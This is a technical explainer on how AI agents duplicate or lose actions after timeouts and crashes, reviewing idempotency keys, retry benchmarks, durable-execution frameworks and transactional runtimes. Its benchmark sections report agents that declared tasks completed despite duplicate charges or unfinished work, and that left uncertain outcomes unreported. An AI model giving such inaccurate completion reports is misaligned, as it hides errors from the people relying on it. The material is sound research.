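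A conditional write takes effect only if the stored data meets a condition. To add 10 dollars to a balance of 50, the caller can ask the database to set the balance to 60 and the version number to 8 if the version is still 7. If the caller sends the same request again, the version is already 8, so the database changes nothing. The caller can't tell from the rejected write whether its own earlier attempt or somebody else's update changed the version, so it helps to store an operation identifier in the same row.

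Neither method usually works for sending an email, so the harness can keep its own table of operations. AWS recommends checking such a table before acting and using conditional writes in DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, so that two parallel retries can't both create a record. The harness must create the record before it sends the email. If both retries send the email first, the database will refuse the second record only after the customer has received two emails. Even with the right order, a crash after the record is created leaves it unclear whether the email went out.

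Checking whether the original request took effect before retrying reduces the risk of a duplicate. Mansoor and colleagues use this check when a service doesn't support idempotency keys, but they acknowledge that simultaneous retries can still produce duplicates. A duplicate can also occur if the original request takes effect just after the check.

### The Model Context Protocol's idempotent hint

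An MCP server, the program that offers tools to an agent, can label a tool with a field called idempotentHint. In the Model Context Protocol's developer documentation, a true value means that repeated calls with the same arguments have no additional effect on the tool's environment. The protocol's maintainers (2026) wrote in March that a harness might treat a tool with this label as "safe to retry on failure". The default is false, so a harness should assume that an unlabelled tool is unsafe to repeat. Many servers omit the labels, and harnesses vary in how strictly they observe the defaults.

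Even when the label is set to true, it doesn't guarantee that repeating a call is safe. A server's developer may have set it wrongly, and a malicious server can supply a false label. The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, requires harnesses to treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The label also doesn't make the server deduplicate calls. Even an accurate label covers only calls with the same arguments, so it doesn't cover resending an email with different wording.

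Model Context Protocol's request identifiers can't serve as idempotency keys either. According to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July version removed a feature that let a client reconnect after a broken connection and collect the messages it had missed. The client must now resend the request with a new identifier. Under the protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server must treat a closed response stream as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical. If the server has already charged a card, stopping doesn't reverse the charge, and the new request looks like a new purchase.

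Two months earlier, the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) had warned that the protocol does not directly enforce idempotency and that developers who have to provide it often overlook it. The July list of changes adds no idempotency key. A tool's developer can still add one as an ordinary argument, as Munjal does for a refund tool, and the harness can fill it in so that the model doesn't have to. The tool can then accurately carry the idempotent label, because "the same arguments" includes the same key.

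## Can a careful model avoid duplicates without keys?

When a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, an agent whose charge request times out can still check whether the charge exists and resend it only if it is missing. A capable model may use this method, called verify-before-retry, without prompting. Several experiments from 2026 tested it. The method works very well if the original request has run or permanently failed by the time of the check, but badly if the request is still on its way.

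### The LIMBO benchmark

Li ran the largest of these experiments in a sandbox called LIMBO, which simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. In one of its twelve kinds of task, which is close to the bookkeeper's request, the model has to charge two or three customers for an invoice and notify the finance department. Only two of LIMBO's eleven non-idempotent write operations, card charges and posts to Mastodon, accept a key. Li tested nine models from five companies in a minimal harness and three production ones, for a total of 25,930 runs.

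In most runs, LIMBO disturbed one chosen write with one of twelve faults. Faults that left no doubt about what happened, such as a reply that the service was busy, caused almost no duplicates. The table shows four that did cause duplicates.

| Fault | What the agent sees | What the service does | Duplicates, frontier models | Duplicates, weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | Timeout | Runs the request once | 0.5% | 18% |
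| Misleading error | Error 500 | Runs the request once | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit | Timeout | Runs the request 90 seconds after it was sent | 56% | 70–71% |
| Redelivery | Success | Runs the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The frontier group has six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The weaker group has two, GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code 1.1 Flash. Li excluded the ninth model, GPT-4.1, from the pooled figures because it completed only 87% of its runs.

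A program graded each run by comparing a ledger of the services' actions with what the task required, so no language model had to judge the results. A duplicate counted even if the agent later reversed it, because a customer refunded for a double charge has still paid twice. A run achieved exactly-once success if the agent completed the task and no effect happened more often than it should.

### When the original request has finished

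If a request ran but its acknowledgement was lost, an immediate check will show the charge in the list, so the agent should not send it again. Frontier models rarely created duplicates because they nearly always checked, not simply because they avoided retries. When the request had never run, agents completed the task in 99% of runs and created a duplicate in 0.6%.

The 500 error misled models more often than the timeout did. In one of Li's runs, GPT-5.4 mini emailed a release announcement, got a 500 error and immediately sent the email again, even though the first copy had gone out.

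All these instructions ended by asking for every action to happen exactly once, a request people seldom write. Li removed that sentence and reran the same episodes with six models. When a check could resolve the fault, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22%. Most of the increase came from weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%, compared with 4% to 7% for frontier models. A bookkeeper who just asks for a charge should expect a duplicate rate higher than the 0.5% figure, especially from a weaker model.

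Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) found much less caution than LIMBO did. It gave agents identical timeouts in pairs of worlds, one where the action had taken effect and one where it hadn't. By Li's account, five models working on 81 software-engineering templates retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. Weaker models or different instructions may explain the difference, since the choice of model and the instructions both had large effects in Li's own runs.

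A harness can also do the checking. Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper that does this and tested it with one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks over 300 runs. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% on a task that included sending a welcome message, and from 76% to 20% on one that involved recording an invoice. But they instructed the comparison agent to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, so the gain over a model left to its own judgement could be much smaller.

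Li rebuilt the wrapper in LIMBO. With it, exactly-once success stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5 and went from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol, because those models were already checking. MAI-Code improved from 59% to 62%.

Mansoor and colleagues also ran a version that checked but never resent anything. It completed the task in about 80% of runs and produced duplicates in 20%, while the full wrapper completed it in 72% and produced duplicates in 28%. The test covered a single task at a single fault level, so the difference may be due to chance, though each retry does create another opportunity for something to go wrong.

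### When the request is still on its way

In one of Li's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 posted a product announcement to LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the account's recent posts, found no announcement and posted it again. It then opened a ticket, sent an email and reported that it had finished. The original post went up 90 seconds after the agent first sent it, so the announcement appeared twice. The agent had followed the standard advice by checking before it retried, but the original post had not yet appeared when it checked.

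Li proves that better reasoning can't fix this. Suppose a charge times out at time *t*₀ and the service doesn't accept keys. Consider two worlds that differ only in what becomes of the request:

1. In one world the request never runs. In the other it runs at time *t*₀ + *δ*.
2. Suppose the agent always completes the task in the world where the request never runs, within some time *T*. It can do that only by sending the charge again, so it resends by *t*₀ + *T*.
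3. Let *λ* be the service's lag, the time a new charge takes to show up in its records, and let *δ* be longer than *T* + *λ*. Until the agent resends, every query then returns the same answer in both worlds.
4. The agent has the same information in both worlds, so it resends in both. Where the original was merely late, the customer pays twice.

The argument applies however capable the agent is. An agent can avoid duplicates without keys if it sometimes leaves the task unfinished, for example by asking a person or reporting the charge as uncertain. It can also avoid them if the service publishes a limit Δ on how long a request can remain in flight, though few services do. The agent can then wait until *t*₀ + Δ + *λ*, check once and trust the answer.

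Given the same announcement and the same fault, GPT-6 Astra asked the human operator instead of posting again, and the announcement appeared once. It duplicated the action in 25% of late commits, the lowest rate of any model, while Grok 4.7 did so in 72%.

When a request is redelivered, the agent sees an ordinary success and has no reason to check for a duplicate. Only a key on the first attempt would have prevented it. All eight models in the pooled results had duplicate rates of 74% or 75%, because the rate depends almost entirely on how many of the tested writes had neither a key nor natural idempotence. A different set of tools would give a different rate.

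Li used a statistical model to explain the variation in duplicates. For faults that an immediate check resolves, the choice of language model accounted for 53% of the explained variation and the tool contract for 30%. For late commits and redelivery, the contract accounted for 81% and the language model for 8%. Li decided to separate the faults this way after the analysis plan was set. The planned analysis pooled them and attributed just 9% to the language model, which hides how much a good model helps after a lost acknowledgement.

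### The price of waiting

Waiting works well if the delay is short and known. Li tested software that held back each repeated write for a set time, checked the service's records and let the write through only if the original was still missing. Every late request in the test landed after 90 seconds. A two-minute wait achieved exactly-once success in 99% of runs, slightly better than offering keys on every write.

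Li then drew the delays from a range of 40 seconds to two hours. The table gives exactly-once success and the average simulated length of a run.

| Policy | Fixed 90-second delay | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39%, 2.9 minutes | 34%, 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99%, 3.8 minutes | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99%, 6.2 minutes | 67%, 6.1 minutes |
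| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84%, 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, agent attaches them | 91%, 0.9 minutes | 92%, 0.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, software attaches them | 93%, 1.5 minutes | 94%, 1.5 minutes |

The delays were log-uniform, which means that a delay between one and two minutes was as likely as one between 30 and 60 minutes. For a wait of Δ seconds, the chance that the original has landed is

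P(*δ* ≤ Δ) = ln(Δ/40) / ln(180) for 40 ≤ Δ ≤ 7,200.

Each doubling of the wait therefore increases the share of delays covered by only about 13 percentage points. An hour should cover 87% of delays, and it covered 82% of those in Li's sample. Even a policy given the exact time each request would land took 19.5 minutes per run, far longer than using keys.

Li chose this distribution as a model, and the success rates depend on its shape. Nobody knows whether real delays follow it. But without a known upper limit on delays, some late requests will arrive after any fixed wait has ended.

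In 123 runs with late commits, the agent decided on its own to wait at least a minute before resending, and all 123 ended with a duplicate. In nearly all of them, the service's records lagged behind events, and the agent waited for the documented lag, counting from the timeout. That wait is always too short when the request commits after the timeout. For example, if new posts take three minutes to appear in a list and the request is still in flight at the timeout, the post can't appear until more than three minutes after the timeout.

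### Checks that made things worse

In Li's results, frontier models duplicated more writes when the service let them look up past actions than when it didn't. After faults in which the request did take effect, they duplicated 13% of writes that they had no way to look up, compared with 28% of non-idempotent writes with up-to-date records and 31% of those with lagging records. When the agents had no way to check, they asked the operator in 87% of cases. When they could check, they usually did, and they trusted the answer even if the request was still in flight.

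The comparison has two limitations. The 13% comes from a single tool, because posting to the social network X was the only operation that agents couldn't look up. LIMBO's operator also inspects the true state of the service and replies after 15 simulated minutes, by which time a request with a 90-second delay has taken effect. A real employee might check sooner and see the same incomplete list as the agent.

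Software that checks for the agent can have a similar effect. Li built a guard, a layer around the tools that attached keys where the service accepted them, checked before any identical resend and blocked some repeats that it couldn't check. It also added notes to tool results to tell the model that an outcome was unknown and that the guard would verify before any retry. With the guard, the share of late commits in which GPT-6 Sol asked the operator fell from 12% to 3%, and the share in which it checked and resent rose from 59% to 88%. The guard's check couldn't detect a request in flight any better than the model's own, so late-commit duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

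The same guard raised MAI-Code's overall exactly-once success from 59% to 76%. It seems to have replaced what the model would otherwise have done, which helps a careless model and can hurt a cautious one. Li suggests attaching keys silently, or telling the model that an outcome is uncertain without implying that the guard can resolve it.

Tool descriptions also affected the duplicate rate, which rose from 22% to 34% when Li deleted the statements about how far each service's records lag. Adding an explicit warning that a write was not idempotent didn't help; the rate was then 24%.

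### Keys on every write

Keys resolve the late commit without the agent having to find out what happened, because the late original and the retry carry the same key. Li proves that a request resent with the same key takes effect exactly once. The proof also covers a batch that stopped halfway, if the service can resume it where it left off.

To measure the benefit of keys, Li changed the simulated services so that every non-idempotent write accepted a key, and described the new argument in each tool's documentation. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Late-commit duplicates fell from 61% to 9% and redelivery duplicates from 74% to 7%. When the guard also attached keys, exactly-once success reached 99% across the tested faults.

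The remaining duplicates came from agents that misused keys. In late-commit runs, agents reused the original key in 432 resends and never created a duplicate. In another 56 resends, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those produced duplicates, since a key on the second attempt can't protect the first. In two more, the agent made a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates. IdempotencyBench (Gopnal Swamy, 2026) had already shown with scripted agents that keys protect only if they stay the same across retries. Scripted agents can't show how often a real model will change a key, but such changes were rare in Li's runs.

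It can be much more common if the context contains a tempting alternative. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, tested single decisions after a timeout on four simulated software tasks. They consider a retry justified under the rule

justified = protected by a valid key, or (ended and had no effect, in every world in *W*)

where *W* is the set of hidden worlds consistent with what the agent has seen and what the service guarantees. An ordinary "not found" doesn't meet the second condition, because the request may still be in flight or the records may lag. The rule judges the decision by what the agent could know, so an unjustified retry counts against the model even if it happens to turn out well.

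Each model's prompt included the original key and a statement that only this key would prevent a duplicate. Some prompts also included a second, invalid key. When this second key was labeled an "alternative key string", GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions. When it was labeled a "candidate recovery key", Luna retried with the correct key in only 10 of 40, used the invalid key in 11 and left the problem unresolved in 19. New phrasings produced a similar gap, with 113 of 120 decisions correct versus 27 of 120. Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time.

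Liu and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning and allowed only short answers, so Luna might do better under ordinary settings. Their results also show that a single decision can be a poor guide to how a model handles a whole task. In a separate test without keys, GPT-5.6 Sol cautiously left the problem unresolved in all 128 decisions, yet a model of the same name created duplicates in 65% of LIMBO's late commits. The settings differed too, but an agent with up to 40 tool calls has many chances to abandon a cautious first choice.

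Both sets of results support making the harness responsible for the key. Li recommends that it assign one key to each intended action and replace any different key the model supplies on a retry. Otherwise, the choice of harness made little difference. The duplicate rate was 26% with the minimal harness, 27% with GitHub Copilot CLI, 29% with Hermes and 30% with Codex CLI. When every write accepted a key, GPT-5.6 Sol produced no duplicates in any of the four harnesses.

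A harness that retries without keys can cause duplicates even when the model is careful. When Li switched on a layer that imitates client libraries' automatic retries, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. The layer resent the request before the model learned of the timeout, so the model couldn't first check whether the original request had succeeded.

### Why UndoBench found almost no difference

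One set of results seems to contradict all this. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, compared plain retries, idempotency keys and verify-before-retry on twelve business workflows, using Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. In one test the agents recovered in 78% of runs with plain retries, 79% with keys and 77% with checking. These rates cover only runs where the same agent could complete the task without a fault:

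recovery rate = P(success with the fault | success without it).

In that test, the fault occurred before the service had changed anything, so resending was safe and neither a key nor a check could improve on it. The methods' results differed when faults occurred at other moments. The table covers the four workflows that Sah and colleagues tested with faults at all three points.

| When the fault struck | Plain retry | Keys, where accepted | Verify before retry |
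|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the reply arrived | 43% | 46% | 75% |

None of these four workflows accepts a key, so the columns for keys and plain retries are, as expected, nearly the same. The full set of twelve is a better test of keys, although only three accept them. After a lost acknowledgement, agents recovered in 21% of runs with plain retries and 33% with keys. When Sah and colleagues made all twelve accept keys, the recovery rate rose to 97% and duplicates disappeared. Most of the remaining failures came from malformed replies from the model provider before the agent had called any tool.

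A change that stops partway is a different problem, because someone has to repair or finish it. In one workflow, the interrupted operation left a lock file, and the version-control program Git could not continue until someone removed the file. Checking helped only in the workflow where the agent could inspect the half-finished work and had a permitted way to complete it.

The lost-acknowledgement test favours caution because the change had always gone through. An agent that never repeated a request would avoid every duplicate without losing any work. In seven of the twelve workflows, the checking software had no way to look up the change, so it declined to resend and scored 100%. The same policy would leave the work undone whenever the request hadn't run.

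### Leaving the work undone

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, tested fifteen open-weight models, small enough to run on a single computer, on tasks that included rebooking trains and processing refunds. For twelve tasks that change something, they made the first call of a key operation return an inconclusive status in two runs. The operation had taken effect in only one of them.

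With clear replies, the agents reached 70 of 180 goals (39%). With inconclusive replies, they reached 81 of 360 (22.5%). Almost all of the drop came from cases where the operation hadn't taken effect, in which agents reached only 14 of 180 goals. When it had taken effect, they reached 67 of 180, nearly as many as with clear replies.

Duplicates were not the main cause. The inconclusive reply occurred in 310 runs, and in 235 of those the agent neither successfully checked the affected item nor successfully retried the operation. Most of these agents submitted their work as finished. Of the 235 runs, 52 of the 119 where the operation had worked reached the goal, and none of the 116 where it hadn't did. Only 12 agents retried before checking. Zhu and colleagues chose these breakdowns after seeing the results, and each model attempted each version of a task once, so the figures for individual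 models are rough.

LIMBO's agents, by contrast, completed 99% of tasks when a request had never run. The models in AGIBenchmark were mostly weaker, but its two strongest lost the most, each falling from 11 of 12 goals to about half. The reply may also matter, because a timeout is a familiar sign of trouble, while a model can more easily read an inconclusive status as a success. Counting only duplicates would have made AGIBenchmark's agents look fairly safe.

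An agent's final report is a poor guide to either kind of error. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate, and in 90% of them the agent reported the task as completed, which would give a bookkeeper no reason to look for a second charge. The report form had a field for operations with an uncertain outcome, and the agent left it empty in 80% of these runs. This wasn't necessarily dishonest, because an agent gets no sign of a redelivery and may finish before a late request lands. After a timeout, though, it does know that an outcome was uncertain.

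### From simulated services to real ones

All these experiments used simulated services because researchers can't make a real payment company run a request exactly 90 seconds late, and because they need a complete record of effects to count duplicates that the agent missed. The simulations reliably show what can happen after a given fault, but not how often the fault occurs.

Li's 56% is the chance of a duplicate given a late commit. Suppose 1 in 1,000 writes times out and 1 in 50 of those timeouts is a late commit. A million writes would then produce 20 late commits and about 11 duplicates. These frequencies are invented, and the true ones could be far higher or lower for a particular service. The drop from 28% to 4% also depends on the mix of faults Li chose to inject.

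The large number of runs also makes the results look more precise than they are. LIMBO's 25,930 episodes come from twelve task templates, and runs of the same template tend to succeed or fail together. After allowing for this, Li gives a 95% interval of 57% to 86% for most models' redelivery rate. UndoBench has the same limitation, because its main tests repeat just twelve workflows.

Both benchmarks leave out some real difficulties. UndoBench injects one fault per run, while a real outage may affect several services at once. RetryBench's simulated service never deletes a key, so it can't show what happens when an agent resumes after the key has expired. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes recovery software that checks key expiry, among other things, before it allows an action. The software's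 guarantees depend on the capabilities that the service has declared. If a service's documentation says it keeps keys for 24 hours but it really deletes them after one, a retry two hours later can charge the customer again, even if the model and the harness have done everything right.

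## What happens when an agent crashes halfway through a task?

In the experiments on lost and late requests, the network or a service failed while the agent kept running, but the agent's own software can fail too. A server may restart, the harness may run out of memory, or a cloud platform may stop a program that has run too long. Suppose an agent has to create an order, charge the customer's card 40 dollars and email a receipt, and its machine crashes after the charge. If the harness kept its progress only in memory, the restarted agent has only the original request, so it will probably create a second order and charge the card again.

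### Recording steps and replaying them

Durable execution avoids this by saving the result of each completed step somewhere that survives a crash. For this task, it works as follows:

1. The harness calls the model, which asks for a new order. The harness saves this reply in a log.
2. The harness runs the order tool and saves the result, order number 512.
3. The harness calls the model again, and it asks for the charge. The harness saves the reply, charges the card and saves the confirmation.
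4. The machine crashes.
5. A new process runs the same program from the beginning. At each step with a saved result, it reads the result from the log and skips the work.
6. When the log runs out, the program continues normally. It calls the model, which asks for the email.

Replay works only if the program reaches the same steps in the same order as in the first run, so that each saved result goes to the step that produced it. A fixed script does this as long as it saves anything that could vary, such as the time or a random number. In an agent, the model's replies determine the steps, so the harness has to save the replies as well. If it saved only the tool results and asked the model again, the model might send an invoice instead of charging the card, and the log would no longer match the program's steps.

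Even a small change in the model's reply can cause a duplicate. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank that rejected any transfer with a reference number it had already seen. The agent ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. After the transfer, the harness restored the agent to a checkpoint saved before the transfer. The model then wrote a different reference number, so the bank accepted the repeated transfer as a new one. This happened in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without.

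The 100% rate partly reflects the task, because a model that has to invent a random reference will almost never invent the same one twice. A reference based on the order number would have been more likely to stay the same after the restore. But no setting makes a model fully repeatable. Zheng and colleagues point out that rounding differences in the hardware can change a model's output even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. *AgentRewind* (2026), a system that lets agents return to earlier checkpoints, therefore restores earlier model outputs from its log instead of generating them again.

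The harness should save each model reply before running the tool call in it. If it crashes before saving the reply, it has to call the model again, but no action has been taken. If it runs the tool first and crashes before saving the reply, the model may choose a different action after the restart, and the log will have no record of the original one.

### The gap between the effect and the record

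Durable execution still leaves a gap in step 3, the same one Brooker described for workers taking tasks from a queue. If the machine crashes after the charge but before the harness saves the confirmation, the restarted program charges the card again.

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, killed a program at chosen moments, resumed it, and counted its effects in a separate ledger. The effect occurred once when Khan killed the program just before it, but twice, every time, when the kill came just after the effect and before the framework had saved its record.

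The gap is short, so a crash at a random moment will usually miss it. If a run lasts *L* seconds and the gap lasts *g* seconds, a crash at a uniformly random moment falls in the gap with probability *g*/*L*. For a ten-minute run and a gap of 0.2 seconds, that is 1 in 3,000. But some crashes aren't random. If a fault makes the harness crash whenever it reads a payment confirmation, every such crash falls in the gap. If the harness then restarts automatically, it would charge the card again on each restart.

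An agent that saves its progress more often can still crash between making a charge and recording it, because the charge and the record are in different systems and one has to change first. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) counts a retry as safe only if there is evidence that the action never ran or protection against duplicates. The log provides neither for a step that was under way when the machine crashed.

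### What a step guarantee covers

AWS's durable-execution toolkit for Lambda, its service for running programs on demand, lets developers choose how each step handles a crash. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* describes two settings. Under at-least-once, the default, the toolkit begins saving a "start" record but runs the step without waiting for the save to finish. If a crash interrupts the step, the toolkit runs it again. Under at-most-once, the toolkit saves the start record before running the step. If a crash leaves a start record with no result, the toolkit reports the step as interrupted and doesn't rerun it as part of that attempt.

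Both guarantees apply to a single retry attempt, not to the whole workflow. If a developer chooses at-most-once for a card charge but leaves automatic retries on, the toolkit treats an interruption as a failure and starts a new attempt, which may charge the card again. With three attempts allowed, the customer could pay three times, even though each attempt charged the card at most once.

AWS therefore recommends turning off retries for such a step. According to its documentation, this guarantees that the step runs at most once, although AWS calls it "exactly once" in one warning. If the machine crashes after saving the start record but before sending the charge, the customer never pays.

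The table shows what happens to the 40-dollar charge under three arrangements, assuming the order is already in the log, the machine crashes only once and the payment service honours keys.

| When the machine crashes | At-least-once, no key | At-most-once, no retries, no key | At-least-once, with a saved key |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the start record, before the charge | 1 charge | 0 charges | 1 charge |
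| After the charge, before its result is saved | 2 charges | 1 charge, reported as interrupted | 1 charge |
| After the result is saved | 1 charge | 1 charge | 1 charge |

Without an idempotency key, the resumed program faces the same choice as a caller whose request timed out, and neither option produces exactly one charge in every row. Under at-most-once execution, someone also has to investigate each interrupted step, because the log doesn't show whether the customer paid. With a key, the program can send the charge again, and the service recognises the duplicate.

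As with any retry, the program has to save the key before it sends the charge. AWS recommends generating the key inside a step, because a random key generated outside a step changes on replay. Creating the order needs similar protection, because a crash just after the order tool runs could lead to a second order, which a key on the charge wouldn't prevent.

AWS also advises treating a duplicate-request error after a retry as success, because the error usually means that the earlier attempt worked. This isn't safe with every service. Stripe's "conflict" response can mean that the original request is still running and may fail.

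### Temporal, Restate and LangGraph

Temporal and Restate are general durable-execution systems that developers also use for agents, while LangGraph is an agent framework from LangChain. They save different things, and LangGraph repeats more work after a crash.

| System | What it saves | What it can repeat after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The result of each activity, a unit of outside work | An activity that took effect before its result was saved |
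| Restate | The result of each wrapped model call or tool step | A step that took effect before its result was saved |
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Task results and checkpoints of the workflow's state | The same, plus some tasks whose results it had already saved |

Temporal replays workflow code from a history of events. Anything that interacts with the outside world, which would include model calls and tool calls, belongs in an activity. By default, Temporal retries an activity if the machine running it crashes before reporting a result, so a charge still needs an idempotency key.

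*Durable AI Loops* (Ewen, van Dongen and Shilman, 2025), written by three of Restate's developers, shows how to add their system to an existing agent. The agent's developer wraps the model so that Restate saves every reply, and wraps the outside call inside each tool. After a crash, the agent continues from the last completed step. At the time, Restate didn't support parallel tool calls without extra work, because tools that run side by side may reach their steps in a different order during replay.

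Ewen and colleagues say that Restate can guarantee end-to-end idempotency between agents that call each other through it, because it manages both the caller and the receiver. It doesn't manage an outside payment company, so the guarantee stops at the company's interface.

According to LangChain's *Durability*, LangGraph lets developers choose whether to save progress before the next step starts, while that step runs, or only when the whole workflow exits. With the last setting, a crash partway through loses that run's progress. LangChain also advises developers to make workflows deterministic and idempotent, and to put side effects inside tasks.

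Khan tested LangGraph 1.2.9, the current release in July 2026, using simple programs in place of a language model. LangGraph didn't repeat completed tasks after a pause for human approval, but after a crash it repeated a completed task even though the result was already in its database. According to LangGraph's documentation, it stores these results so that successful work doesn't have to run again. Khan also ran a short workflow that saved its progress five times, and killed the process after each save. The resumed workflow repeated completed work in all four cases where it hadn't yet finished.

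Developers can also combine LangGraph with Temporal. With Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, Temporal handles durability and LangGraph needs only a temporary in-memory store. Khan didn't test Temporal or Restate, so the results don't show how well this combination recovers.

Khan found that the agent framework CrewAI repeated completed work when it resumed a workflow from a checkpoint, although its documentation says it doesn't. CrewAI rebuilt its saved state from the initial values, so a counter in that state had the correct final value and only the external ledger showed the duplicate. With pydantic-graph, another framework, a crash inside a step left a file that it couldn't restore, so the workflow never resumed and therefore didn't duplicate any work.

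Resuming a workflow twice can also duplicate actions, even without a crash. Khan had several processes deliver the same human approval to one paused LangGraph workflow at the same time. With 16 processes, the approved action happened 16 times in each of the ten repetitions. The workflow didn't mark the approval as used until the approved step had finished, so a slow step left more time for another copy to start. Restate has a feature that avoids this kind of race by running one instance per session and queuing other requests.

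### Undoing completed steps

If a resumed task can't finish, for example because the ordered item has sold out, the steps that already succeeded need to be undone. A saga, a design that Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced in 1987, pairs each step with a compensating action that reverses it as far as possible, such as cancelling the order or refunding the charge.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, applied this to agents early on. They write the steps as *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ and their compensations as *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs

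*C*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₂, …, *C*₁

which undoes the earlier steps in reverse order. The sequence leaves out *C*ⱼ because a failed step supposedly has nothing to undo. But if the charge times out after the customer has paid, a saga that treats the timeout as a failure will cancel the order and keep the money. It has to find out what happened to the charge before it can choose the right compensations.

Compensation also can't put everything back exactly as it was. An agent can't unsend an email by sending a correction, and a double charge may overdraw the customer's account before the refund arrives. The compensating action can itself time out or crash, so a refund needs an idempotency key and a saved record, just as a charge does.

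Chang and Geng's SagaLLM keeps the information needed for each compensation outside the model's context, so the model can't lose track of it. They tested it in March 2025 on planning problems, including one in which a family had to reorganise a Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. Claude 3.7 on its own left the oven unattended and moved dinner from 6:00 to 6:30, although the instructions ruled out both. SagaLLM used separate agents with short contexts to do the checking. The results support storing constraints outside a long conversation, but they don't show how well an agent can undo real bookings or payments, because the compensations in the tests only changed entries in a schedule.

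### Holding actions back until the task succeeds

An agent's runtime is the part of the harness that carries out its actions. Several runtimes from 2026 borrow the idea of a transaction from databases, in which either all of a group of changes take effect or none do.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies the idea to data analysis. Its agent works in cycles of exploring the data, running code and checking the result. If a check fails, the runtime discards that cycle's files and removes the attempt from the agent's memory before the agent tries again. On 104 tasks from the KramaBench benchmark, the agent scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code using the same model, Qwen3.5. Removing failed attempts seems to help, since the score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed work stayed in the files and memory. These scores measure the quality of the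 analysis. The experiment included no crashes, payments or emails, so it doesn't show whether the runtime prevents duplicate actions.

Atomix deals with outside actions directly. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, sort actions by whether the runtime can delay or reverse them:

| Kind of action | Example | While the task runs | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Booking a hotel | Runs immediately | The runtime cancels the booking |
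| Can wait | Writing a local file | Waits | The runtime discards it |
| Irreversible | Sending an email | Waits | The email never goes out |

The agent receives a reply that the email is in a queue, and it can continue with the task. Atomix sends the email once the group of actions is complete and no earlier work can still affect the same resources. Each transaction *T* has a number *e*(*T*) that fixes its place in the order. For every resource *r* that *T* read or may change, a counter called the frontier records how far earlier work has finished. *T* can take effect only if

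frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every such *r*.

If another agent is still changing the same hotel booking, for instance, the confirmation email waits.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with simplified versions of other recovery methods on customer-service tasks, using GPT-4.1. When each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly. A method that restored a checkpoint and replayed the work completed 16, which is effectively a tie. The other methods, including sagas, completed at most 7% of tasks.

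Atomix was better than checkpoint replay and sagas at stopping emails that should not have gone out after a task failed. In 500 such cases for each method, sagas sent the email 80% of the time, because they act immediately and compensate later. Checkpoint replay sent it 40% of the time, and Atomix never did. Two other methods that hold back irreversible actions also sent none of these emails, but they needed more code for each tool. All the methods delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out.

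These results depend on a developer labelling each tool correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the email tool, Atomix sent 60% of the unwanted emails. If a task has two irreversible actions, the runtime has to release them one after the other, so the second may fail after the first has gone out. Atomix saves keys to catch duplicates after a crash, but the researchers checked this only with small software tests on a single process, and they don't claim full exactly-once behaviour across crashes.

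Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, give more detailed rules for crashes. Cordon applies changes to a separate copy of the agent's files and puts outside actions in an outbox. It then checks the task as a whole before making the changes permanent and releasing the actions. What it does after a crash depends on how far it had got:

| Before the crash | After the restart |
|---|---|
| The task was ready but nothing had run | Cancel it |
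| Some commands had run | Ask a person to review it |
| Cordon was checking the whole task | Check it again |
| Cordon was making file changes permanent | Finish if the files match a saved list; otherwise undo the changes |
| An outside action had gone out | Don't resend it without evidence that it failed to complete |

In 45 workflows designed to include a harmful action, such as leaking a password, Cordon stopped the action every time before it took effect. Versions of existing defences stopped 14. This tested security checks more than crash recovery. In a separate test, Cordon undid a deliberately bad step in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly in all 15 trials. Resetting and cleaning the files with Git failed in 3 of the 15 because Git didn't restore some file permissions. These trials covered local files, which a runtime can copy and restore, but not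 a crash in the middle of an outside payment.

An outbox protects against failures before it releases an action, but a crash during the release leaves the same gap as the card charge. If the runtime crashes after sending the receipt but before marking it as sent, the customer may get a second copy unless the mail service recognises the receipt's idempotency key.

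## Why do models repeat themselves?

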